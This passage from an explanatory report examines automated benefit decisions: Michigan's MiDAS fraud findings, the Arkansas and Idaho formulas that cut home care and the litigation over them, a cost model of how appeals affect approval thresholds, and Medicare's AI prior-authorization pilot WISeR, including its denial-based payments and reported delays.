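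A case could go from the first flag to collection without anyone looking at it. In other cases staff took part, most often by opening the investigation. The agency's files marked a stage "batch" if MiDAS had completed it automatically. For another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, an employee opened three fraud investigations, and MiDAS decided and closed them within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Employees who made the decision themselves applied the same logic trees, so an unanswered questionnaire still led to a fraud finding. CSG had recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed. The agency stopped automated fraud findings in August 2015.

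### How the agency arrived at 93%

The agency and the US Department of Labor carried out the review after federal officials raised concerns. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged as fraud and found no fraud in 20,965 of those it reviewed. A federal appeals court later mistakenly credited this review to the state's Auditor General, who had done a separate audit. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), that audit found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed.

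The 22,427 cases were not a random sample, because the agency started with findings that the computer had made alone, then moved on to those involving staff. It published the final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The last row below combines the agency's two groups.

| Findings reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
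| All findings by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Findings referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All findings that people had not appealed | 62,784 | about 70% |

If the second row includes the whole first review, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining computer-only findings. This figure is approximate because the agency's case counts changed between announcements. The 93% therefore overstates how often MiDAS was wrong, even for computer-only findings. The lower figure for investigators may mean they caught some mistakes or received stronger cases. They still let through nearly 10,000 findings that the agency later withdrew.

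The agency said that most of the people whose fraud findings were reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. By the definitions in this report's first section, asking them to repay the money was a correct denial and penalizing them for fraud was a wrongful one. When the penalty was four times the overpayment, it made up 80% of the bill.

Other reversals meant only that the agency could not prove its case. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency explained that 72% of the reversals in the staff-assisted group by then involved averaging wages, a method that the Department of Labor had since disallowed. Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often didn't, so some of these claimants may have concealed earnings.

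### The counts that are missing

The review covered only people whom the agency had accused. That is enough for one of the three figures that an outsider would want.

| Figure | Calculation | What the review supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accusations that are wrong | Wrong accusations ÷ all accusations | Both counts |
| Wrongful-denial rate | Honest claimants accused ÷ all honest claimants screened | An approximate top number only |
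| Wrongful-approval rate | Fraudulent claimants not accused ÷ all fraudulent claimants screened | Neither count |

The agency reversed about 44,000 findings. If each involved a different person, MiDAS would have wrongly accused 8.8% of honest claimants if it screened 500,000 of them, or 4.4% if it screened a million. The number screened is hard to estimate from the caseload of those two years because, according to Gilman, MiDAS searched up to six years of old claims. The amount of fraud it missed is even less certain. About 18,700 findings remained after the review. MiDAS would have missed about 10% of all fraud if another 2,000 cases went undetected, and 73% if 50,000 did.

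Gilman's figures for another system show how much the choice of denominator matters. Early in the pandemic, California paid 10 million unemployment claims, and a Thomson Reuters product called Fraud Detect flagged 1.1 million of them as suspicious. The state suspended benefits for all those claimants and later cleared more than 600,000. Gilman calls this an accuracy of 46%, but that is the share of flagged claims that the state didn't clear. If those claims were all fraudulent and all the unflagged claims were honest, about 55% of the software's flags were wrong, but it wrongly flagged only 6.3% of honest claimants (600,000 of 9.5 million), and its accuracy was 94%. Some of the unflagged claims were surely fraudulent, which would make the true accuracy lower and the wrongful-denial rate slightly higher.

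Michigan could have obtained the missing counts by investigating a random sample of claims, including ones that MiDAS had passed. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) recommends regular random checks of this kind for AI in benefits offices, especially where a system strongly influences the decision.

The 93% reversal rate is damning even without those counts. In the first review, the agency reversed about 14 findings for every one it upheld. Accusing that whole group was better than accusing nobody only if failing to penalize one real fraudster is more than 14 times as bad as falsely accusing one person. For all the unappealed findings together, it would have to be more than about 2.4 times as bad. The agency could recover an overpayment without calling it fraud, so by not accusing a real fraudster it gave up only the penalty and perhaps some deterrence,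 which hardly seems enough to justify 14 false accusations.

The agency did keep track of the money. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that penalties and interest from people accused of fraud had grown from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature had just taken $10 million of that money to help balance the state budget. Under new leadership, the agency still publicized such totals. Its *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) opens with 162 people charged, 90 convictions and more than $90 million recovered. A total of money recovered can't reveal wrongful denials, because it includes money taken from people who did nothing wrong. Under MiDAS, a wrongful accusation brought in several times the disputed benefit whenever the agency managed to collect, whereas a state today saves little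 or nothing by wrongly refusing a family SNAP benefits.

### What happened to the people accused

*"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (Gerdes, 2016), a briefing for bankruptcy lawyers, gives the example of a $6,000 overpayment that becomes a $30,000 debt. Bankruptcy often gave no relief because the agency would argue that the whole debt arose from fraud and that the court should not cancel it. Gilman reports foreclosures, suicide attempts, and people who struggled to find work because a fraud finding appeared on their background checks. Her article puts the number of bankruptcies at more than a thousand in one place and over 11,000 in another, so the true number is uncertain. The state dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

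Many people learned of the accusation only when the state took their money. MiDAS posted notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, and mailed others to old addresses. Michelle Davison, another plaintiff, gave the agency her new address in December 2014, but the agency never sent the questionnaire again. She testified that she found out when the agency intercepted her tax refund. The agency collected $5,983.71 from Mendyk's refunds and wages while several of its letters to her were coming back undelivered.

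The evidence on whether the agency notified claimants is mixed. Gilman, drawing on allegations summarized by an appeals court, writes that the agency sent no emails, letters or calls telling people to check their accounts. The district court later found that MiDAS had emailed some of them. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, admitted that she periodically deleted the agency's emails, and said she had no reason to read them because she was no longer claiming benefits. But even claimants who read everything would have struggled to respond, because the notices explained why the agency thought it had overpaid them but not why it thought they had done anything on purpose.

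In early 2017 the state settled a federal case, *Zynda v. Arwood*, by agreeing to suspend collection and review the automated findings. Michigan also passed a law forbidding fraud findings based only on mismatches that a computer had identified. The agency's review led to $20.8 million in refunds. A class action in state court, *Bauserman*, settled for another $20 million, and two of the companies behind MiDAS paid a total of $180,000 to settle *Cahoo*. In a 2023 ruling in that case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (available on FindLaw), the appeals court granted the agency's supervisors immunity because the four remaining plaintiffs had received some notice and a chance to appeal before the state took any money.

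### Whether the system presumed guilt

Gilman argues that fraud-detection systems in welfare programs start from a "fraud-first presumption", in which agencies treat a discrepancy as evidence of dishonesty and leave the claimant to disprove it. MiDAS made this an explicit rule by counting failure to answer a questionnaire as proof of intent. Gilman also quotes a former caseworker who said that staff could lose their jobs for accidentally approving too much, but faced no consequences for refusing people who qualified. She wants agencies to start by assuming that claimants need support, test systems before using them, publish performance data, and keep people involved in decisions. Keeping people involved may not prevent wrongful accusations, though. Michigan's investigators worked from the same rules as MiDAS, and the agency reversed 44% of the findings they had handled.

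The agency answered that it could protect honest claimants "while remaining vigilant in terms of fraud". Fraud takes money meant for people who are out of work. Later, during the pandemic, Michigan paid up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims*, and an anti-fraud tool was out of use for part of that time. When auditors criticized the agency, it replied in *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023) that lawmakers of both parties had urged it to rush money to people in need.

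Gilman agrees that this fraud was real and cites a federal estimate of $100 billion to $135 billion nationwide, or 11% to 15% of benefits paid. But she attributes most of it to criminal groups using stolen identities. Their applications often contained perfectly matching data, so a rule that looks for mismatches would tend to pass them while catching the woman who halved her paycheck. An agency that looked for different signs could therefore accuse fewer honest people without missing more fraud.

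Checks aimed at identity thieves can also hurt honest claimants, as they did when California suspended 600,000 claimants. In December 2022, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, Michigan had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments related to nearly 80% of them. Withholding payments will have stopped some thieves, but any honest claimants in those cases were still waiting for their money.

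## Home-care cuts in Arkansas and Idaho that people could not contest

Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays for aides who help some disabled adults get out of bed, wash and eat at home. Arkansas and Idaho each adopted a formula to set how much of this help a person got. Many people then got less help, and nobody could tell them why. Michigan could refund the money it had taken from people it falsely accused, but giving someone more help next month doesn't make up for a night they spent unable to reach the toilet.

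### Arkansas replaces nurses' judgment with a formula

Before 2016, nurses from the Arkansas Department of Human Services visited disabled people and used their own judgment to set weekly hours of care, up to 56. That January the department switched to Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, a method of sorting people into categories by need. As Lecher (2018) describes in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an assessor still asked a long list of questions, but only about 60 of the answers counted. Those answers determined the person's category through a kind of flowchart, and the state set a number of hours for each category. On a handful of items, a score of 3 instead of 4 could reduce some people's care by dozens of hours a month.

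Tammy Dobbs went from 56 hours of home care a week to 32, though her cerebral palsy had not improved. Almost half the people in the program, ARChoices, lost some help, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit (2022). Seven of them sued in state court, alleging an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. After the cuts, people went without food, stayed in soiled clothes, missed treatments and were more likely to fall, according to another summary by the legal research service Midpage (2017).

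A cut is not necessarily a wrongful denial. Arkansas said the nurses' decisions had been arbitrary and open to favoritism, and that a substantial percentage of people gained hours under RUGs. Recipients replied that the state had shown no evidence of favoritism and couldn't produce data on how many people had gained or lost hours. Without an independent measure of need, no one can calculate a wrongful-denial rate from the "almost half" figure.

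The errors that came out later are better evidence. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, sued in federal court on behalf of Ethel Jacobs. At the trial, he asked Brant Fries, president of the research group that designed the method, to work out her category. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the state had been using the wrong calculation. The software vendor had installed a version that left out diabetes. Fries later reported that this had hurt about 19% of beneficiaries. He refused to call it an error because New York had chosen the same version and he considered the choice between the two versions "very, very marginal".

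The vendor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, an error that nobody defended. It produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours of care. AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) reports that both problems were found only during litigation, after a careful examination of the code and its technical documents.

Individual appeals had not uncovered either error. De Liban told Lecher that at one point 196 people had appealed and nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who argued about procedure. Nurses could not help because they did not know how the computer reached its answer. When officials learned of the cerebral palsy error, they discussed by email whether people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to challenge it. One official eventually wrote that compensating people "feels like the right thing to do".

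### What the Arkansas courts decided

In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on the letters announcing the cuts but against her on the claim that the system lacked ascertainable standards. The department had to explain in plain terms why it was reducing someone's care, but it could keep the formula.

The state case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, depended on a different kind of notice, which state law requires an agency to give the public about what a proposed rule will change. The department's notice had not mentioned that a formula would replace nurses' discretion. In November 2017 the Supreme Court of Arkansas upheld a temporary order protecting the seven plaintiffs from cuts under RUGs. According to Midpage's summary of the ruling, the plaintiffs had shown harm that money could not repair and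 were likely to prove that the notice was inadequate. They also did not have to go through the department's own appeals first.

In May 2018 the trial judge ruled that the notice had been inadequate and barred the Arkansas Department of Human Services from using RUGs for anyone until it adopted the rule properly, according to the department's website. (*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) attributes the ban to a federal court, but a state judge issued it.) The department responded with an emergency rule, and the judge held the department in contempt (Davis, *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*). The Supreme Court of Arkansas later overturned the contempt order. By the time it reached the department's appeal against the ban, there was a new rule and the trial court had lifted the ban, so the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot (*Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*,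 2019).

None of the *Ledgerwood* rulings decided whether the formula gave people the right number of hours. An agency that loses on this ground can announce the same formula properly and use it again.

### Idaho's secret budget tool

Idaho gives each adult in its developmental disabilities program an annual budget for care. An assessor fills in a form about needs such as feeding and toileting, and software calculates the budget from the answers. For one plaintiff, K.C., the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then adjusted the total for the other answers on the form.

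In July 2011 Idaho changed the formula. Many budgets fell, some by as much as 42%, according to The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020). The letters gave the new amount without explaining the decrease, as a summary by Midpage (2015) notes. The state refused to reveal the formula, which it considered a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

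The lawsuit revealed how the state had built the tool, and the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives the details. The state began with 3,512 participants' records and discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Hundreds of the others had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and one listed a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records. The judge put the loss at 66%, which is roughly the share lost after the first 1,300 were removed, but the loss from the original 3,512 was 79%.

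The state's own officials estimated that the tool set budgets too low for 10% to 15% of the program's roughly 3,600 participants, which is 360 to 540 people. The state had never checked how many budgets were actually too low. A program manager testified that the state had meant to test the tool regularly, but that lawyers advised it to stop during the litigation.

Participants could appeal, but appealing was hard. They had to show that their "health and safety" required more money, a phrase that neither the legislature nor the agency had defined. Officials who turned them down at the first stage gave no reasons. Participants could look at answers in the booklet that assessors used to score their abilities, but a publisher's copyright kept them from copying the answers or using the booklet at a hearing. A few points in those scores could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Preparing a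 case took hours of work that the state paid nobody to do, and 859 participants had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them.

In March 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits. This violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. He ordered the state to submit plans for improving and regularly testing the tool, defining "health and safety", letting people use the booklet in appeals, and finding each participant a competent helper before confirming a cut. He rejected the plaintiffs' claim that having budget limits at all was discrimination, and found too many factual disputes to decide whether the cuts would force particular people into institutions.

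### The test from Mathews v. Eldridge

Winmill relied on *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing. The Court set out three considerations for deciding how much procedure a person is due:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and how much further safeguards would probably help;
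3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that those safeguards would require.

Winmill's ruling on the booklet shows how judges weigh these factors. The scores strongly affected people's care. Assessors copied numbers by hand between many pages and worksheets, so mistakes were likely, and participants could not prove a mistake without the booklet. The publisher, however, feared that it would lose sales and that people would learn the "right" answers. Winmill thought a protective order could address most of those concerns, and he ruled for the participants.

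The second consideration covers only wrongful denials. An overpayment does not deprive its recipient of anything, so wrongful approvals enter the test mainly through the third consideration, as a cost to the government. A court therefore cannot assess the risk of wrongful denial from an overall accuracy figure. Systems A and B from the first section were equally accurate, but an eligible applicant was four times as likely to be wrongly denied with B.

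Idaho tried a defense of this sort, arguing that the average participant spent less than their budget allowed, which suggested that budgets were generous. Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics", since hundreds of people could still have too little even if others had money left over.

Lawyers can still argue about which rate measures the "risk". The 10% to 15% estimate covers all participants, and since all of them should have had an adequate budget, it is close to a wrongful-denial rate. Winmill also noted that officials had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered under an earlier process of human review, which the state later abolished. That figure is weak evidence about the typical participant, because people with inadequate budgets were presumably more likely to ask for reconsideration. But it is good evidence about the value of a safeguard, which is the other half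 of the second consideration.

### How appeals change the approval threshold

The first section's formula sets the approval threshold at C_WA / (C_WA + C_WD), where C_WA is the cost of a wrongful approval and C_WD the cost of a wrongful denial. This assumes that wrongful denials are final. If appeals can reverse some of them, a stricter threshold may be justified.

Let a be the share of wrongly denied people who appeal, r the share of those appeals that succeed, and s the share of the harm that a late reversal undoes. On average, appeals then undo a × r × s of the harm. The effective cost of a wrongful denial is

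C_WD × (1 − a·r·s),

and the system should approve when

q > C_WA / (C_WA + C_WD × (1 − a·r·s)),

where q is again the probability that the person deserves approval. These three quantities correspond to what makes a decision contestable. People must learn of it (or a will be low), understand it well enough to show what is wrong (r), and have it reversed in time to matter (s).

The table uses invented values and a cost ratio of 4 to 1.

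| Appeals | a | r | s | Approval threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | 0.20 |
| Few people appeal | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| Reversals come too late for most of the harm | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| Fairly good on all three | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Very good on all three | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.48 |

Because the three values are multiplied, a single low one makes an appeal system a very weak reason for strictness. Even if all three are 0.7, the threshold rises only from 0.20 to 0.28. An agency that says "they can always appeal" is implicitly claiming values close to those in the bottom row.

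Arkansas was nowhere near it. If all 196 people who appealed had their hours wrongly cut, r was 9/196, or under 5%. Even if everyone had appealed and winning had undone all the harm, the threshold would have been only 0.21. Some of the 196 may have received the right number of hours, so r could have been higher. If only a quarter of them had their hours wrongly cut, and all nine winners were in that quarter, r was 18% and the threshold, under the same assumptions, was 0.23.

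The value of s was probably low as well. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer for the Arkansas plaintiffs, sovereign immunity generally prevents people on Medicaid who sue a state from recovering benefits they have already lost. Suing for future benefits has also become harder in some states. In August 2025, the Eighth Circuit rejected a Nebraska woman's suit over a notice ending her coverage because she had not alleged an ongoing violation of the law, according to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*.

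Averages can also make appeals look more protective than they are. Suppose half the people wrongly denied would suffer 2 units of harm and 90% of them appeal, while the other half would suffer 6 units and 10% appeal, with r and s at 0.9 for everyone. Using the average harm (4) and the average appeal rate (50%) in the formula gives a threshold of 0.30. Calculating the harm that remains after appeals for each group, then averaging the two, gives a threshold of 0.25. A similar pattern seems likely in Idaho, where people with severe disabilities and no family stood to lose the most and were least likely to manage an appeal.

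### Costs that the simple formula leaves out

The formula wrongly ignores the burden of appeals. If a, r and s were all 1, it would set the threshold at 1. The agency should then deny everyone who was not certain to qualify and rely on appeals to correct the wrongful denials, which is absurd.

Let K be the cost of one appeal, to the agency and the person together, and b the share of rightly denied people who also appeal. A wrongful denial now costs an extra aK on average, and a correct denial, which used to cost nothing, costs bK. The condition for approval becomes

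q > (C_WA − bK) / (C_WA − bK + C_WD × (1 − a·r·s) + aK).

In the bottom row of the table, the threshold falls from 0.48 to 0.36 if the cost of an appeal, K, is half that of a wrongful approval and 30% of rightly denied people appeal. K is not small in home care. An Idaho service coordinator testified that hearings usually took two to four hours, after many hours of gathering documents and lining up witnesses.

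Agencies can sometimes reverse wrongful approvals too. If an agency recovers half the cost of each one, C_WA is halved, and the bottom row's threshold falls from 0.48 to 0.32. This matters more for cash than for care, because a state can't take back an aide's visit and can only ask for money from someone who probably has little. As with overpaid food assistance, part of the cost then moves from the treasury to the recipient.

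Limited budgets, however, make wrongful approvals more harmful. ARChoices has a limited number of places, so wrongly approving one person may keep out another who qualifies. If a share p of wrongful approvals each deprive one qualifying person of the same care, and other costs are ignored, C_WA is p × C_WD and the threshold without appeals is p / (1 + p). The threshold is 0.5 if every wrongful approval displaces someone. Using a cost ratio of 4 to 1 amounts to assuming that a quarter of them do.

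When the total amount of care is completely fixed, though, even a correct approval leaves less for somebody else. The agency then has to rank people by how much they need the next hour instead of applying a threshold to each person. This is the best argument for what Arkansas did. Fries told Lecher that perhaps everybody should get more care, but that a formula backed by studies lets officials do what they can with the resources they have.

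The argument justifies having a formula, but not the faults in this one. Miscoding cerebral palsy put some people in a lower category than the method prescribes, so they lost hours. The method also set only the proportions of hours between categories, and the state chose the total. Vincent Mor, a health policy researcher and member of the group that designed the method, called that choice "as much a political as a service administration issue".

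The derivation also treats each error as separate, but a coding error affects everyone with the same condition. An appeal that finds the bug could help hundreds of people at once, but appeals usually help only the person who wins. Tech Policy Press points out that the algorithm stays the same after an individual wins, so the next person has to appeal again.

### What to do when there is no working appeal

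Without an effective appeal, the threshold goes back to the low value based on the harms alone. Somebody still has to decide what happens to a person the system would turn down, and there are at least four options.

| Default | Whom it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continue current benefits until someone reviews the cut | People already receiving care | Care for some who no longer qualify |
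| Send doubtful cases to a person | Anyone the software is unsure about | Staff time and delay |
| Approve provisionally, then check | New applicants | Care the state can't take back, and a painful withdrawal later |
| Let software approve but never deny | Everyone | A person must make every denial |

The case for continuing benefits during a review is strongest for people already in the program. The same threshold applies here. If a wrongful cut counts as four times as bad as a wrongful approval, the state should keep paying when there is at least a 20% chance that the cut is wrong. Idaho officials raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered, about three times that level. Dobbs's cut was 24 hours a week, or 240 hours over a ten-week review. If the state continued her care during that time, it would pay for 240 hours she didn't need if the cut was right, but spare her 240 hours without help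 if it was wrong.

Medicaid rules require states to continue a person's care during an appeal if the person appeals in time. Arkansas broke these rules after it adopted another assessment tool in 2019. In the case before the Eighth Circuit in 2022, three people had asked to keep their care until their hearings but lost it for two to three months. The department conceded this and called it a mistake. The plaintiffs alleged that the department's computers were programmed to make cuts no later than the tenth day after a notice, and that at least 30 other people had lost care in the same way. The court let the case proceed without deciding whether these allegations were true. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the state then settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to fix its appeals process.

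A later proposal by the Arkansas Department of Human Services would continue benefits automatically during an appeal unless the person opts out. That protects people who appeal but don't know they can ask to keep their benefits. Protecting people who never appeal would require the state to delay every cut until someone had checked it. Fries advises states that adopt his methods to keep existing recipients on their old hours or adjust them gradually, and he said that Arkansas ignored this advice.

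New applicants have no benefits to continue. Provisional approval would help them, but some would receive care and then lose it. ARChoices once allowed provisional service plans, but the same proposal removed that option. There is little evidence from either state on how much provisional care went to people who turned out not to qualify, so a state can only guess at the cost.

Sending cases to a person is the most common suggestion, and the evidence for it is mixed. Idaho's reconsideration process, in which reviewers had authority to change the result, is the best example in its favor, although a raised budget does not prove that the original was wrong. After the state abolished reconsideration, hearing officers could send a case back but could not alter the budget. Richard Eppink, legal director of the ACLU of Idaho, told Lecher that the people hearing appeals would say it was "beyond my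 authority and my expertise" to question the formula. In Arkansas, an assessor sat with each person and could see how disabled they were, but had no power over the hours. Calo and Citron add that people strongly tend to defer to a computer's answer, and that officials in the Arkansas case admitted they often lacked the expertise to detect its errors.

Michigan's fraud investigators were in a similar position, since they applied the software's own rules. Reviewers seem to help much more when they can gather their own evidence and overrule the system than when they can only confirm that it worked as designed. Human judgment also has errors. If Arkansas was right about favoritism among its nurses, returning the decisions to them would have brought back some of that favoritism.

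Barring automated denials gives the most protection in theory, but it requires enough people to make the decisions. When the Arkansas judge banned RUGs, the state had no approved substitute. It asked the federal government whether nurses could set hours again, and an official answered that they could not use their discretion to do so, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The federal government had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. A ban with no substitute can leave new applicants waiting, and for someone who qualifies, waiting several months is much like being wrongly denied.

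A state could avoid the worst of this by letting the software approve clear cases immediately, continuing care for everyone already enrolled, and using its reviewers only for new applicants whom the software would turn down. It would also need to check a random sample of the approvals, since nobody appeals those. This costs more than automatic cuts and might have to last a long time. Idaho settled *K.W. v. Armstrong* in 2016 and agreed to develop a new system. Eight years later the court appointed a special master to speed up the work, and according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page, the state has yet to put a fair system in place.

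## AI review of medical claims in Medicare

Medicare is the US health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. More than half of beneficiaries are instead in Medicare Advantage, where the government pays private insurers to cover them.

Prior authorization requires a doctor to get the payer's approval before giving a treatment. It is routine in Medicare Advantage, where insurers decided 1.7 requests per member in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF. Traditional Medicare decided about 2 requests per 100 people. In January 2026, it began to use prior authorization more widely, with technology companies reviewing the requests.

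### How WISeR works

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model started on January 1, 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and will run through 2031. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, assigned a company to each state. In the first year the companies review 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, skin substitutes for chronic wounds, and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. CMS left out emergency care and services where a delay would put patients at substantial risk.

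The companies use AI to check each request against Medicare's existing coverage rules. A licensed clinician must review every request that a company plans to deny. This resembles the option of letting software approve requests but never deny them, though how closely depends largely on how carefully the clinician reviews each request. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna allege that its doctors denied claims in batches, at a rate of about one claim per second.

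Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), companies should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to speak to a clinician. A formal appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment and billed for it, and Medicare has refused the claim. A patient whose doctor won't take that financial risk has no refused claim to appeal.

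Doctors may also skip prior authorization, but the company then reviews the claim after the treatment and before Medicare pays.

### Whether the payment rewards denials

The companies earn money from denials and nothing from approvals. For a denied request, CMS calculates the payment as

benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends in that area when it covers the service. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare's regular contractors were already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100% for a company that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for one that earns 60% to 84%, and 90% for anything lower.

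For a service with a benchmark of $2,000 and a discount of 10%, a denial brings the company $450 with a good quality score and $405 with the worst. A company with the worst score could make up the difference by issuing about 11% more denials that qualify for payment.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes other safeguards. A company loses its payment if the doctor gets the denial reversed, either by resubmitting the request within 120 days or by appealing. The company is paid only once per patient and service, no matter how many times it denies the request, and it bears the cost of each further review. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the program. CMS promised in a fact sheet posted by Warren County, New Jersey, that companies would be "financially penalized for inappropriate denials".

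Losing the payment deters only the wrongful denials that somebody gets reversed. Suppose the company is paid $450 for a denial, and handling a denial costs it $50 more than handling an approval. Wrongly denying a request is then profitable unless the chance of reversal is above 89%. Even if doctors got 95% of wrongful denials reversed, a company that considered only this payment would deny any request less than 94% likely to qualify. These figures are invented apart from the payment formula. Audits or a clinician's conscience may well outweigh the money, but the payment itself clearly favors denial.

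Hanson points out in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that Medicare pays its regular claims contractors for the cost of their reviews. Paying WISeR companies the same way would remove the reward for denying, but also weaken their incentive to look hard for waste. States face a related problem with food assistance, where the penalty depends on payment errors but not on wrongful denials.

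### What the released records show

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about WISeR. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September and over 800 more in October. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) summarizes the September pages.

Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health, which covers Washington, denied more requests than it approved. By comparison, traditional Medicare denied 22.9% of the requests it reviewed under its older prior authorization rules in fiscal 2024. However, CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected many of them were wasteful, so a high denial rate could be partly justified. Companies can also deny a request because its paperwork is incomplete, whether or not the patient needs the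 treatment.

According to Hanson, CMS wrote to Virtix in March about complaints from providers and about incomplete or blank decision letters. The letter also mentioned "denial patterns that raise questions", because CMS was unsure that Virtix was following the program's rules.

The evidence of delay is stronger. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In February CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. At the University of Washington's medical system, answers took an average of 15 to 20 days, according to data published by the Office of Senator Cantwell. Before WISeR, they took one day for urgent requests and three for standard ones. Almost 100 of the system's patients were waiting for spinal injections.

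Doctors' offices said these delays left patients in pain. On a feedback form about Innovaccer, the Ohio company, one respondent described watching three patients cry at the bedside while they waited for a decision on a procedure for spinal fractures. Another had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that a request needs. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle rancher, spent 10 hours on the road for one injection because his clinic didn't learn that he needed approval until his first visit.

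People who fill in a feedback form are more likely to have had trouble, so these accounts can't show how common such harm is. Hanson also cautions that CMS's letters don't establish that anyone lost medically necessary care. But error rates would miss much of the harm that the doctors describe, because a request approved after the patient has waited two months in pain still counts as a correct approval.

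About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. This plan carried the opposite risk, because approving every request prevents wrongful denials but wrongly approves everyone who does not qualify. Innovaccer also missed an extended deadline of February 5 for its doctors' portal, and CMS threatened to withhold its payments if the company did not correct its problems on time.

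Genzeon took "full responsibility" for its backlog and told CMS that it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed start and said its technical problems had not affected clinical reviews. The release contains no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

### The waste that Medicare wants to cut

Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a reason to provide services that patients don't need. In its request for applications, CMS cited an estimate that about 25% of US health spending is waste. CMS also argues that unnecessary procedures hurt patients, who may pay part of the bill, get an infection, or worry about a test they didn't need.

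There is some evidence that prior authorization saves money. KFF reports that an earlier Medicare program requiring it for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides saved about $650 million over four years, and that CMS expanded the program nationwide after finding that it maintained access and quality.

KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* found that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the targeted services, and that rising prices largely explain the growth in spending. This may limit WISeR's savings, because prior authorization doesn't directly lower prices and CMS has separately changed what it pays for skin substitutes nationwide.

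CMS's 25% estimate covers all US health care. To judge whether Virtix denied too many people, one would need to know what share of Washington requests for these 13 services fail Medicare's rules. Neither the estimate nor the denial counts show this.

Congress may stop WISeR before anyone measures it. In July 2026 the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the program. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but the stopgap spending law that Congress passed, which expires on December 11, left it running.

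### What appeals reveal about wrongful denials

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests and fully or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7%). Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

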